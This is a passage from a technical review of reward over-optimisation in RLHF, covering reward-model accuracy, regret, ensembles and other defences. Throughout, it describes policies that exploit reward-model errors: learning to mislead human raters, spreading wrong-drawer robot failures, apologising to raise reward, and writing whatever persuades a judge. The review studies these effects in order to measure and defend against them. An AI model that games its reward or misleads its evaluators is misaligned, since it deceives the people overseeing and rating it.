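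Agreement rates did not predict this. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people about as often as a fourth person did (65% versus 66% of the time). But GPT-4's labels were more consistent, with one contradicting the majority of three others only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. The decline returned when the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

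Randomly flipping labels makes each comparison less informative. For two closely matched responses, flipping a quarter of the labels halves the measured preference, so estimating the underlying preference equally well takes about four times as many comparisons. Inconsistent labels cannot be the only cause of over-optimisation, because the gold reward also fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the labels were perfectly consistent. Inconsistency probably makes the decline start earlier.

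Errors that people share are harder to study because human ratings contain them too, but one way to detect them is to use tasks with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues found that training made people accept more wrong answers. They then replaced the imperfect training reward with one based on the known solutions and had people evaluate answers to 160 questions. The answers became more accurate, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. People's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the imperfect reward. This suggests that the misleading answers came mainly from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

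Another solution is to ask people again once they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) did this in a study of shopping advice, comparing a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Participants were slightly more satisfied with the immediate-feedback model at first, but their satisfaction with it dropped sharply once they learned the actual outcome. That model had also served them worse by an objective measure. A gold model trained on immediate ratings would not have detected the difference.

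The early part of the curve can be measured with ordinary human ratings. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gave more weight to items with a high proxy score, as the KL-penalised optimum would, and calculated how the average human rating changed. For a small KL divergence $K$, the gain is approximately

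$$A\sqrt K + BK, \qquad A=\sqrt2\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(J,r)}{\sigma_r},$$

where $J$ is the human rating, $r$ is the proxy score and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of $r$. To see where $A$ comes from, multiply each item's weight by $e^{tr}$ for a small $t$. The average rating rises by about $t\operatorname{Cov}(J,r)$, and the divergence is about $t^2\sigma_r^2/2$. Eliminating $t$ gives the first term. With $d=\sqrt K$, the whole expression has the same shape as Gao's best-of-n formula, with $B$ in place of $-\beta$. So that shape is what one would expect near the start of any smooth optimisation of this kind, although $B$ can also be positive.

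Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. For summaries, with one person's ratings as the proxy and the other raters' ratings as the standard, the average gain at $K=0.10$ was 0.215 rating points. The predictions were off by 0.017 points on average, or by 0.031 without the second term. A developer could use this method to forecast the effect of mild optimisation. But even best-of-2 has a divergence of about 0.19 nats, which is beyond the range they checked, and the declines in Gao's experiments occurred at much larger divergences.

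Reweighting existing text may also overstate what training achieves. Choi and colleagues ran a small DPO experiment with a second reward model as the judge. At the same divergence, the trained policy's preferences among fixed responses produced only about half the gain of ideal reweighting.

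## What held-out accuracy says about a reward model

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of responses it did not see during training. Its held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. High accuracy means that the model orders most pairs like these correctly, but optimisation depends much more on which few responses score highest, and by how much.

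### One overrated response

Suppose a prompt has 200 possible responses, and the reference policy produces each equally often. One is harmful, with a true reward of −1, and the other 199 have true rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The reward model scores those 199 perfectly but gives the harmful response a higher score than any of them. It misranks only the 199 pairs that include the harmful response, out of 19,900 pairs in total, so its accuracy is 99%. The table shows the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$.

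| Score of the harmful response | Accuracy | How often the policy writes it | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 100% | almost never | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 99% | 12% | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 88% | −0.77 |
| 2.0 | 99% | 99.9% | −1.00 |

The last three rows have the same accuracy because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Best-of-n also depends only on the order, and it returns the harmful response whenever that response is among the draws. This happens 8% of the time with 16 draws and 99% of the time with 1,000.

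Researchers call the resulting loss regret. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it as

$$\text{regret}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi')},$$

where $J$ is the average true reward and $\pi'$ ranges over all policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. The best such policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. If the limit is the divergence that the policy itself reached, the regret in the last row is almost exactly 1. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Their result, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *CriticHack*, is that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation.

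### Accuracy and results after optimisation

The best evidence in favour of accuracy comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In most of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

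Malik and colleagues then had an 8-billion-parameter language model from the Tulu family write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models selected the responses it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected.

That is a strong result, but only for best-of-16, which is mild optimisation with a divergence of at most 1.8 nats. An overrated response that turns up once in 200 draws will usually be missing from a sample of 16. The benchmark also closely resembles the task it predicts, since both involve picking the best of a few ordinary responses.

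The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models. Those that scored between about 50 and 68 on the benchmark all produced similarly good policies, so the benchmark did little more than separate poor reward models from adequate ones. Policies were much worse if the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, or if it came from a different lineage than the policy. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tulu policy, even though both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. They reported the best checkpoint of each run, so their results don't show any decline after the peak.

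Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped at random. Each model in turn served as the gold reward for the other nine. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a drift penalty. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which understates it. Their better evidence against relying on accuracy is that reward models with similar accuracy led to policies with quite different regret. The design probably also makes accuracy look too predictive, because random flips do not favour any kind of response, and reward models with different systematic biases should be harder to rank by accuracy.

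Ma and colleagues compared six reward models on Personalized RewardBench, which tests how well they predict individual users' preferences. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produced was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. They call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but two unrelated rankings of six items have a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best policy under both methods.

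Their raw scores are more informative than the correlations. A language model scored the responses by each user's criteria. With InternLM2-20B as the reward model, best-of-16 raised the average score on questions about society and culture from 0.14 to 0.19, while PPO without a drift penalty lowered it to 0.01. Both methods used the same reward model, with the same accuracy, so a reward model that selects well among samples may still be a bad training signal.

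### Reward variance

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this using reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over responses that the policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

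The connection to learning is easiest to see if each response $y$ has its own adjustable logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. The derivative of the average reward with respect to that logit is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. The squared length of the whole gradient is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2,$$

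and the right-hand side is the reward variance. If the variance is close to zero, so is the gradient.

Razin and colleagues proved that when low variance makes the initial gradient small, the gradient does not grow quickly, because low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small. The time needed to raise the average of any reward, including the true reward, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

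In the following example, C is the best response, B is second and A is worst. The last two columns give the reward variance for two policies, each of which splits its outputs about evenly between two of the responses and almost never writes the third.

| Reward model | Scores (A, B, C) | Pairs in the right order | Policy writes A and B | Policy writes A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0, 0.1, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
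| Less accurate | 0, 1, 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

For the policy that writes A and B, the less accurate model initially moves B's logit ten times as fast and so raises the true reward faster, but for the policy that writes A and C, the accurate model raises it faster. No ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy. Razin and colleagues proved that, for policies with a separate logit per response, a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than one that orders almost every pair wrongly. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training directly on the ground-truth reward.

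These results are more about how fast training goes than where the policy ends up. In the example, the less accurate model would eventually lead the policy to B instead of C. Variance depends on the unit of reward. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100, so comparing the variance of different reward models requires a common scale. Errors also add to the variance, as the overrated response among the 200 does.

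### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of analysis to sort individual errors by their effect on training. It assumes a simplified policy and exact gradients. When the responses have unrelated features of equal size, each response's logit changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$.

An error is usually harmless if the mistaken score is below the policy's average, because training then makes the response less likely, unless that response is in fact the best one. Errors on responses the policy almost never writes are also harmless at first, because the factor $\pi(y)$ shrinks their effect. However, the proof guarantees this only for short runs, because the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The harmful response among the 200 rose from a probability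 of 0.5% to 99.9%.

A reward model can do damage by giving a bad response a mediocre score, not just by giving it the highest score. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the policy produces the best response, with a reward of 1, 5% of the time. It produces a second response, with a reward of 0.8, 50% of the time, and each of three others, with a reward of −1, 15% of the time. The average reward is 0, so the second response's logit rises at a rate of $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, while the best response's rises at only $0.05\times1=0.05$.

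The best response becomes less likely at first because the second one gains probability much faster. Once the policy almost always writes the second response, the average reward is close to 0.8, and that response has almost no advantage left. The best response still has an advantage but is now so rare that its logit barely moves. Shang and colleagues proved that this stall can last arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough.

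If the second response is bad and the reward model overrates it at 0.8, the policy gets stuck on bad text even though the reward model ranks the best response first. If 0.8 is the correct score, mistakenly lowering it to −1 helps, because only the best response is then above average and its probability rises from the start.

The same thing can happen with automatically checked rewards. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints in every answer. When one constraint was much easier and the model got half credit for each, it could end up learning only the easier one. When it got credit only for satisfying both, it could learn both, but in about half the runs it learned neither.

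### How much harm-aware accuracy helps

Shang and colleagues proposed a new measure, harm-aware accuracy, based on the first class of harmless error. It does not count a wrongly ordered pair as a mistake if the rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, with another reward model as the gold standard. The table's first two columns of numbers show rank correlations between accuracy and the gain in gold reward, calculated from their published results. The last column shows how often a GPT judge preferred the trained policy to the untrained one when the reward model was InternLM2-1.8B.

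| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Win rate with InternLM2-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Llama, 1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1% |
| OLMo, 1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | 63% |
| Qwen, 1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 19% |

The new measure improved the correlation for the two Llama policies and made almost no difference for the others. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none of these correlations does. Shang and colleagues conclude that robust evaluation remains an open problem.

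InternLM2-1.8B ordered 82.8% of the test pairs correctly, but it improved two policies and almost completely ruined a third. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, the most accurate of the 13 reward models gave the lowest win rate (65%) and the least accurate gave the highest (77%), though these win rates come from single runs. The least accurate model was built on Google's Gemma, so a reward model evidently doesn't always need to share the policy's lineage to give a high win rate. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results even less well than accuracy on the training prompts, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding that the prompts should match.

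### Testing the responses that optimisation will favour

Average accuracy over pairs can hide the kind of error that matters. Luo and colleagues show this with Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot at work. The robot had to open the middle drawer. Before training, a random successful attempt scored higher than a random failed one 85% of the time. But in about 17% of the failures the robot opened the wrong drawer, and successes outscored those failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The other failures were easy to recognise and kept the average high.

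Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. A developer who checked only accuracy and the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer.

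Luo and colleagues predict such failures from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Let $c$ be a class of outcomes, such as opening the wrong drawer. Optimisation multiplies its probability by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]}\;\approx\;1+\frac{\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta}$$

when $\beta$ is large, with the averages taken over the initial policy's outputs. The class becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, even if successes score higher still. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts 0.32. In a second task, in which a failure could replace only a success, the relevant comparison was with the successes. The check gave the right prediction in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. It needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared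 with 5,040 for one training run.

Developers of language models could do the same with responses from the policy they are about to train. People would sort the responses into classes, such as confident errors or flattering agreement, and compare each class's average score with the average for the same prompt. Somebody has to think of each class beforehand, and the approximation holds only under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores in each class matter more than the averages.

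A better test would therefore also have people judge the responses with the highest proxy reward, which a developer can find by drawing many responses to each training prompt. In the example with 200 responses, a thousand draws would almost certainly include the harmful one, and it would have the highest proxy reward. In support of this approach, Wen and colleagues found that, for PPO, accuracy predicted performance best when measured on pairs whose preferred response was among the best for its prompt. Judging more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same annotation budget.

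| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | The model orders similar pairs as the annotators did | Rare overrated responses, the size of score gaps, mistakes the annotators share |
| RewardBench 2 | The model picks well among a few samples | Reinforcement learning, especially with other prompts or another lineage |
| Reward variance | Training will not be slow for lack of spread in the scores | Whether the scores are right |
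| Harm-aware accuracy | Few of the wrongly ordered pairs are likely to mislead this policy | Most of the variation in results after training |
| Average score of each class of failure | The named failures will not spread under mild optimisation | Failures nobody named, strong optimisation |
| Human judgement of the top-scoring samples | The model does not overrate what the current policy can already write | Text that only a trained policy would write |
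| Training a policy and judging its outputs | This policy improves with this amount of optimisation | Other policies, longer training, mistakes the judges share |

The last test is the most direct, and it avoids the limit that Lamparth and colleagues proved for fixed sets of responses. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the test is expensive and noisy, and that its result depends on many training choices. The test also usually relies on human approval, the same signal used to train the reward model, so it can miss faults that people like.

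## Ensembles, fresh comparisons and other estimators as defences

A developer who finds that a policy is exploiting a reward model's errors can optimise less or improve the reward estimate. The best-studied way to improve the estimate is to use an ensemble, which means fitting several reward models and combining their scores in the hope that the models make different mistakes.

### Combining the scores

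Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of $k$ reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty on the members' variance,

$$\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The minimum and the variance penalty are rough forms of pessimistic estimation, with disagreement among the members in place of a confidence set.

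Suppose five ensemble members agree about every response except one, which some of them overrate by 10 points. The table shows how much each rule changes that response's score when $\lambda=0.5$, the weight that worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests.

| Members that overrate the response | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | +2 | 0 | −6 |
| 4 of 5 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
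| 5 of 5 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Using the lowest score in the ensemble fully protects against overrating a response as long as one member doesn't share the error, but a single mistakenly low score then gives a good response a low overall score. If all five members overrate the response, no rule for combining their scores helps.

Taking the minimum also requires the members' scores to have a common zero. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so one member may score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others. The minimum is then usually that member's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, similar to the sum-to-zero penalty. The mean doesn't need this correction, because averaging the members' constants only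 produces another constant.

### Two experiments with different conclusions

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five much smaller proxies on those labels. The proxies differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement among annotators.

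With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% when some labels were flipped. The gold reward never declined, even at $n=12{,}500$, when the ensemble used its members' minimum score or a variance penalty, but it did decline with noisy labels when the ensemble used the mean score.

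With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline but didn't remove it until the team added a drift penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no visible loss of performance, whereas a single proxy needed 0.2, which lowered its final gold reward considerably. When the policy trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold, compared with an increase of about 20% under the variance penalty. Training on the mean was evidently moving the policy towards responses that only some members overrated.

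Eisenstein and colleagues concluded more cautiously that ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking. They used human preference data on summaries and on a helpful assistant. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. This let them compare ensembles whose members share their pretraining, like those of Coste and colleagues, with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

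The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about the responses that optimisation selects. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave that choice 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. By this measure, models with the same pretraining shared about half of the first model's excess over models with different pretraining.

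The next table shows the results of reinforcement learning on the summarisation task. Each ensemble uses the mean of its members' scores as the reward. A larger T5 reward model, fitted to the same human data, scores the trained policies.

| Size of reward models | Drift penalty | Single model | Ensemble, shared pretraining | Ensemble, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
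| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

Separate pretraining helped most when the penalty was weak. But with the smallest reward models, even the separately pretrained ensemble's policy got worse when the penalty fell from 0.03 to 0.01. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, to judge policies trained with the largest reward models. PaLM 2 detected more over-optimisation than the T5 evaluator, probably because the T5 evaluator had learned some of the reward models' errors from the same data.

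Some faults persisted with every ensemble. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers contained a list. After training against an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, about half of the policy's answers contained one. On the summarisation task, the summaries and the longest passage copied from the original post both doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members all gave higher rewards to outputs with these changes.

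Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensemble members disagree about responses near the boundary between preferred and rejected, but may all extrapolate in the same way on text far from the training data. Disagreement can therefore be low where the errors are large.

The two conclusions differ partly because of the standard of comparison. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to produce the labels and score the results, so a preference that all the proxies learned from it could not count as an error. Their label noise was also random, so it did not favour any kind of response. Ensembles handle this sort of error best because each proxy tends to overfit it somewhat differently.

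### The error that averaging leaves

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe this limit with a formula. Suppose each of $J$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two members have an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the averaged error and the expected variance among the members are

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

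These add up to $\sigma^2$, so averaging removes exactly the part of the error that shows up as disagreement between members. The rest can't fall below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many members the ensemble has.

In the earlier example with normal errors, quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, and best-of-n picks from 1,000 responses.

| Reward model | Variance of the remaining error | True reward of the chosen response |
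|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 2.29 |
| Five members, independent errors | 0.2 | 2.96 |
| Five members, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.56 |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Perfect | 0 | 3.24 |

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a developer cannot identify the error that all members share from their scores alone. Adding any function of the response to its true quality and subtracting the same function from every member's error leaves every score unchanged. The developer therefore needs outside evidence, such as a stronger judge. But random error in that judge's scores looks the same as an error that all members share. Using two outside standards whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge, avoids this problem because their errors cancel in the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors.

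In one of their audits, four judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent judges. By the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between judges, and adding more judges of the same kind could raise the effective number only to 1.8. The estimate relies on a single outside judge, whose own errors inflate the error the four appear to share, so the true effective number may be somewhat higher.

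In a second audit, five judges scored a very small language model's 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. A perfect judge would have chosen a correct answer for 36.7% of the problems. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0%, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge and 10.8% each for the minimum and the variance penalty. The differences between these rules are well within the margin of error. Averaging over all five judges did beat a typical single judge, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

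In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) studied averaged ensembles whose members are independent draws from one training procedure. They proved that as the number of members $n$ grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average reward, and the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. If the average reward is biased, the policy inherits the bias however many members there are. Developers can't use the theorem to work out how many members they need, because the constant in its bound can be enormous, about a hundred billion in the worst case with scores between −3 and 3 and $\beta=0.25$.

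### Fresh comparisons

New comparisons can correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares, if people recognise it. The developer draws pairs of responses from the current policy, has people compare them, adds the results to the old data, refits the reward model and resumes training. Optimisation has made overrated responses common, so the new pairs contain many of them.

In the opening example, the reference policy writes the overrated false response C 1% of the time, so about 20 of 1,000 pairs drawn from it would compare C with one of the other two responses. The optimal policy at $\beta=0.25$ writes C 64% of the time, so drawing the pairs from it instead would raise that number to about 460. If annotators judge correctly, they prefer the good response B to C in 88% of comparisons. Once the refitted reward model has learned the true rewards, the optimal policy at the same $\beta$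 writes B 96% of the time and C almost never.

If the annotators also mistake C for the best response, they choose it over B 73% of the time, and the refitted model keeps the error, now with more data behind it. Fresh comparisons can fill gaps in the data, but they don't correct a mistake that the annotators share with the model.

Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent sometimes failed without fresh comparisons. This supports collecting them, but it was a small agent in a simple game. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles still help when developers keep refreshing the comparisons.

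Each round of fresh comparisons takes human time, and the next policy may learn to produce another response that the reward model overrates. Developers also need to keep the old comparisons, because a policy that has nearly settled on one style produces pairs of similar responses, which give little information about other kinds of response. Circular preferences can also keep the fitted reward from ever settling. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

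### A reward model that reads the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method meant to keep the reward model up to date without new human labels. A small added network combines the reward model's representation of the text with the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the policy computes internally as it processes a response. The weight on the combined representation starts at zero and rises during training to at most 30% or 40%, depending on the policy.

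After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses to each prompt as preferred and rejected, and refits the added network and the last layer with the Bradley-Terry loss. A second term in the loss favours scores in which one response stands out from the rest. Huang and colleagues say this term widens the gaps between scores, but it first standardises the scores within each group, so their overall spread does not affect it.

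The experiments compare R2M with a fixed reward model and with a version that refits only the last layer on the reward model's own rankings, without the policy's states. The dialogue results, corrected for length, are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the summarisation results are for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

| Reward model | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
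|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Last layer refitted on its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Refitting on the model's own rankings helped slightly on dialogue but clearly hurt on summaries, so the policy's states seem to matter. When random noise replaced them, the win rate on dialogue fell to 25.4%, lower than with the fixed reward model. Training with R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out dialogue comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6%.

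Huang and colleagues also sorted responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model, then compared the policy's hidden states. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploitative responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the groups. The states can therefore help separate the two groups, but they don't show which group is better. R2M takes that information from the reward model's existing scores.

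A case in the same paper shows why this is a weakness. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more because this raised its reward, until training collapsed. Huang and colleagues use the case to illustrate ordinary over-optimisation, not to test their method. But if apologetic responses already rank highest in each group, R2M labels them as preferred and trains the reward model to favour them further. The method's training curves can't rule this out, because they plot the reward model's own scores, which also rise during reward hacking.

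### Ratings and attributes

Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that comparisons are part of the problem because they record which response won but not by how much. A reward model can therefore fit the comparisons perfectly and still have very large errors in its scores. Some of that error is a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the policy, but errors in the gaps between scores do.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The predicted chance that $y$ beats $y'$ is the chance that a rating drawn for $y$ exceeds one drawn for $y'$:

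$$P(y\succ y')=\sum_{s}p(s\mid y)\sum_{s'<s}p(s'\mid y').$$

With continuous ratings and Gumbel distributions of a fixed shape, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model. On a fixed scale, the rating of a response that has won all its comparisons moves towards the top of the scale instead of towards infinity.

The distribution can also represent disagreement. Suppose one response gets a 5 with probability 70% and a 1 with probability 30%, while another always gets a 4. The first wins 70% of comparisons, but its average rating is only 3.8. Training a policy still requires one number to maximise, so the developer has to choose between the average rating and the chance of winning.

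The best of these models, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. The underlying models also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone. Adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to anchor the ratings changed the average by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size.

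A reward model can also learn from separate scores for attributes of a response. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one network to predict both the outcomes of comparisons and scores for several attributes, using shared internal features. They report that existing defences work poorly on responses unlike the training data, and that training on attribute scores makes the comparison-based reward more robust on such responses. Training on comparisons also improves the predicted attribute scores, for which good data are scarce. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on both outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

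The omitted-variable formula for length suggests one reason this could work. If attribute scores teach the network to measure quality more accurately, less unmeasured quality remains for length to predict. The scores can't help with attributes that nobody rated or that the raters misjudge.

### Capping the reward

A developer can pass the reward model's output through a curve that levels off, without changing the model itself. A natural choice is $\sigma(r-r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the score of some ordinary response to the same prompt. Under Bradley-Terry, this is the predicted probability that people prefer the new response to the ordinary one. It can never exceed 1, so the transformed reward doesn't have the heavy tails that can defeat a drift penalty.

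If the adequate response A sets the reference score in the opening example, the transformed rewards are 0.50 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.88 for the false response C. The gap between B and C, which used to equal the gap between A and B, is now smaller. For a fair comparison, we choose $\beta$ so that optimisation still multiplies the odds of B over A by 55, as it did at $\beta=0.25$. The optimal policy then produces C 31% of the time instead of 64%, and the average true reward is 1.36 instead of 0.70.

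The cap matters more when the error is larger. If the reward model scored C at 13 instead of 3, the original policy would almost always write C, while the policy with the cap would do so 78% of the time.

The false response still ranks first, so a small enough $\beta$ will make it dominate. The cap doesn't help best-of-n, because an increasing curve leaves the order of the responses unchanged. It also shrinks real differences among very good responses, so the policy learns them more slowly.

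### Judges that reason before scoring

A generative judge is a language model that writes a critique before it gives a verdict or a score. Writing out its reasoning lets it check a calculation or notice a missing step, which should make it rely less on surface features. The results so far are mixed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists DeepSeek's results for a generative judge and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, each with 27 billion parameters.

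| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry model | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.9% |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% |

The judge did worse on correctness, where written reasoning might have seemed most useful. Accuracy on these benchmarks is also weak evidence of how well a judge will work in training, because a policy trained against it can learn to write whatever persuades the judge. Wang and colleagues note that the policy can exploit the judge's linguistic biases. In the experiment on rubric-based rewards described at the start, training likewise improved ratings from judges with the rubric but not from those without it.

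### Matching defences to errors

| Defence | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged ensemble | Errors that differ between members | Errors that all members share |
| Minimum or variance penalty | Large overestimates by some members | Overestimates by all members |
| Separate pretraining for each member | Part of the error that comes from common pretraining | Errors from common data and similar extrapolation |
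| Fresh human comparisons | Overrated responses that were rare in the old data | Mistakes that annotators share, circular preferences |
| Policy states with the model's own labels | Some loss of accuracy as the policy changes | Overestimates already present in the reward model |
| Ordinal ratings | Score gaps that grow without limit | Biased labels, errors on unfamiliar text |
| Attribute scores alongside comparisons | Surface features that stand in for quality | Unrated attributes, misjudged ratings |
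| Capped reward | The influence of extreme overestimates | Responses in the wrong order |
| Generative judge | Mistakes that a written check can catch | The judge's own biases |
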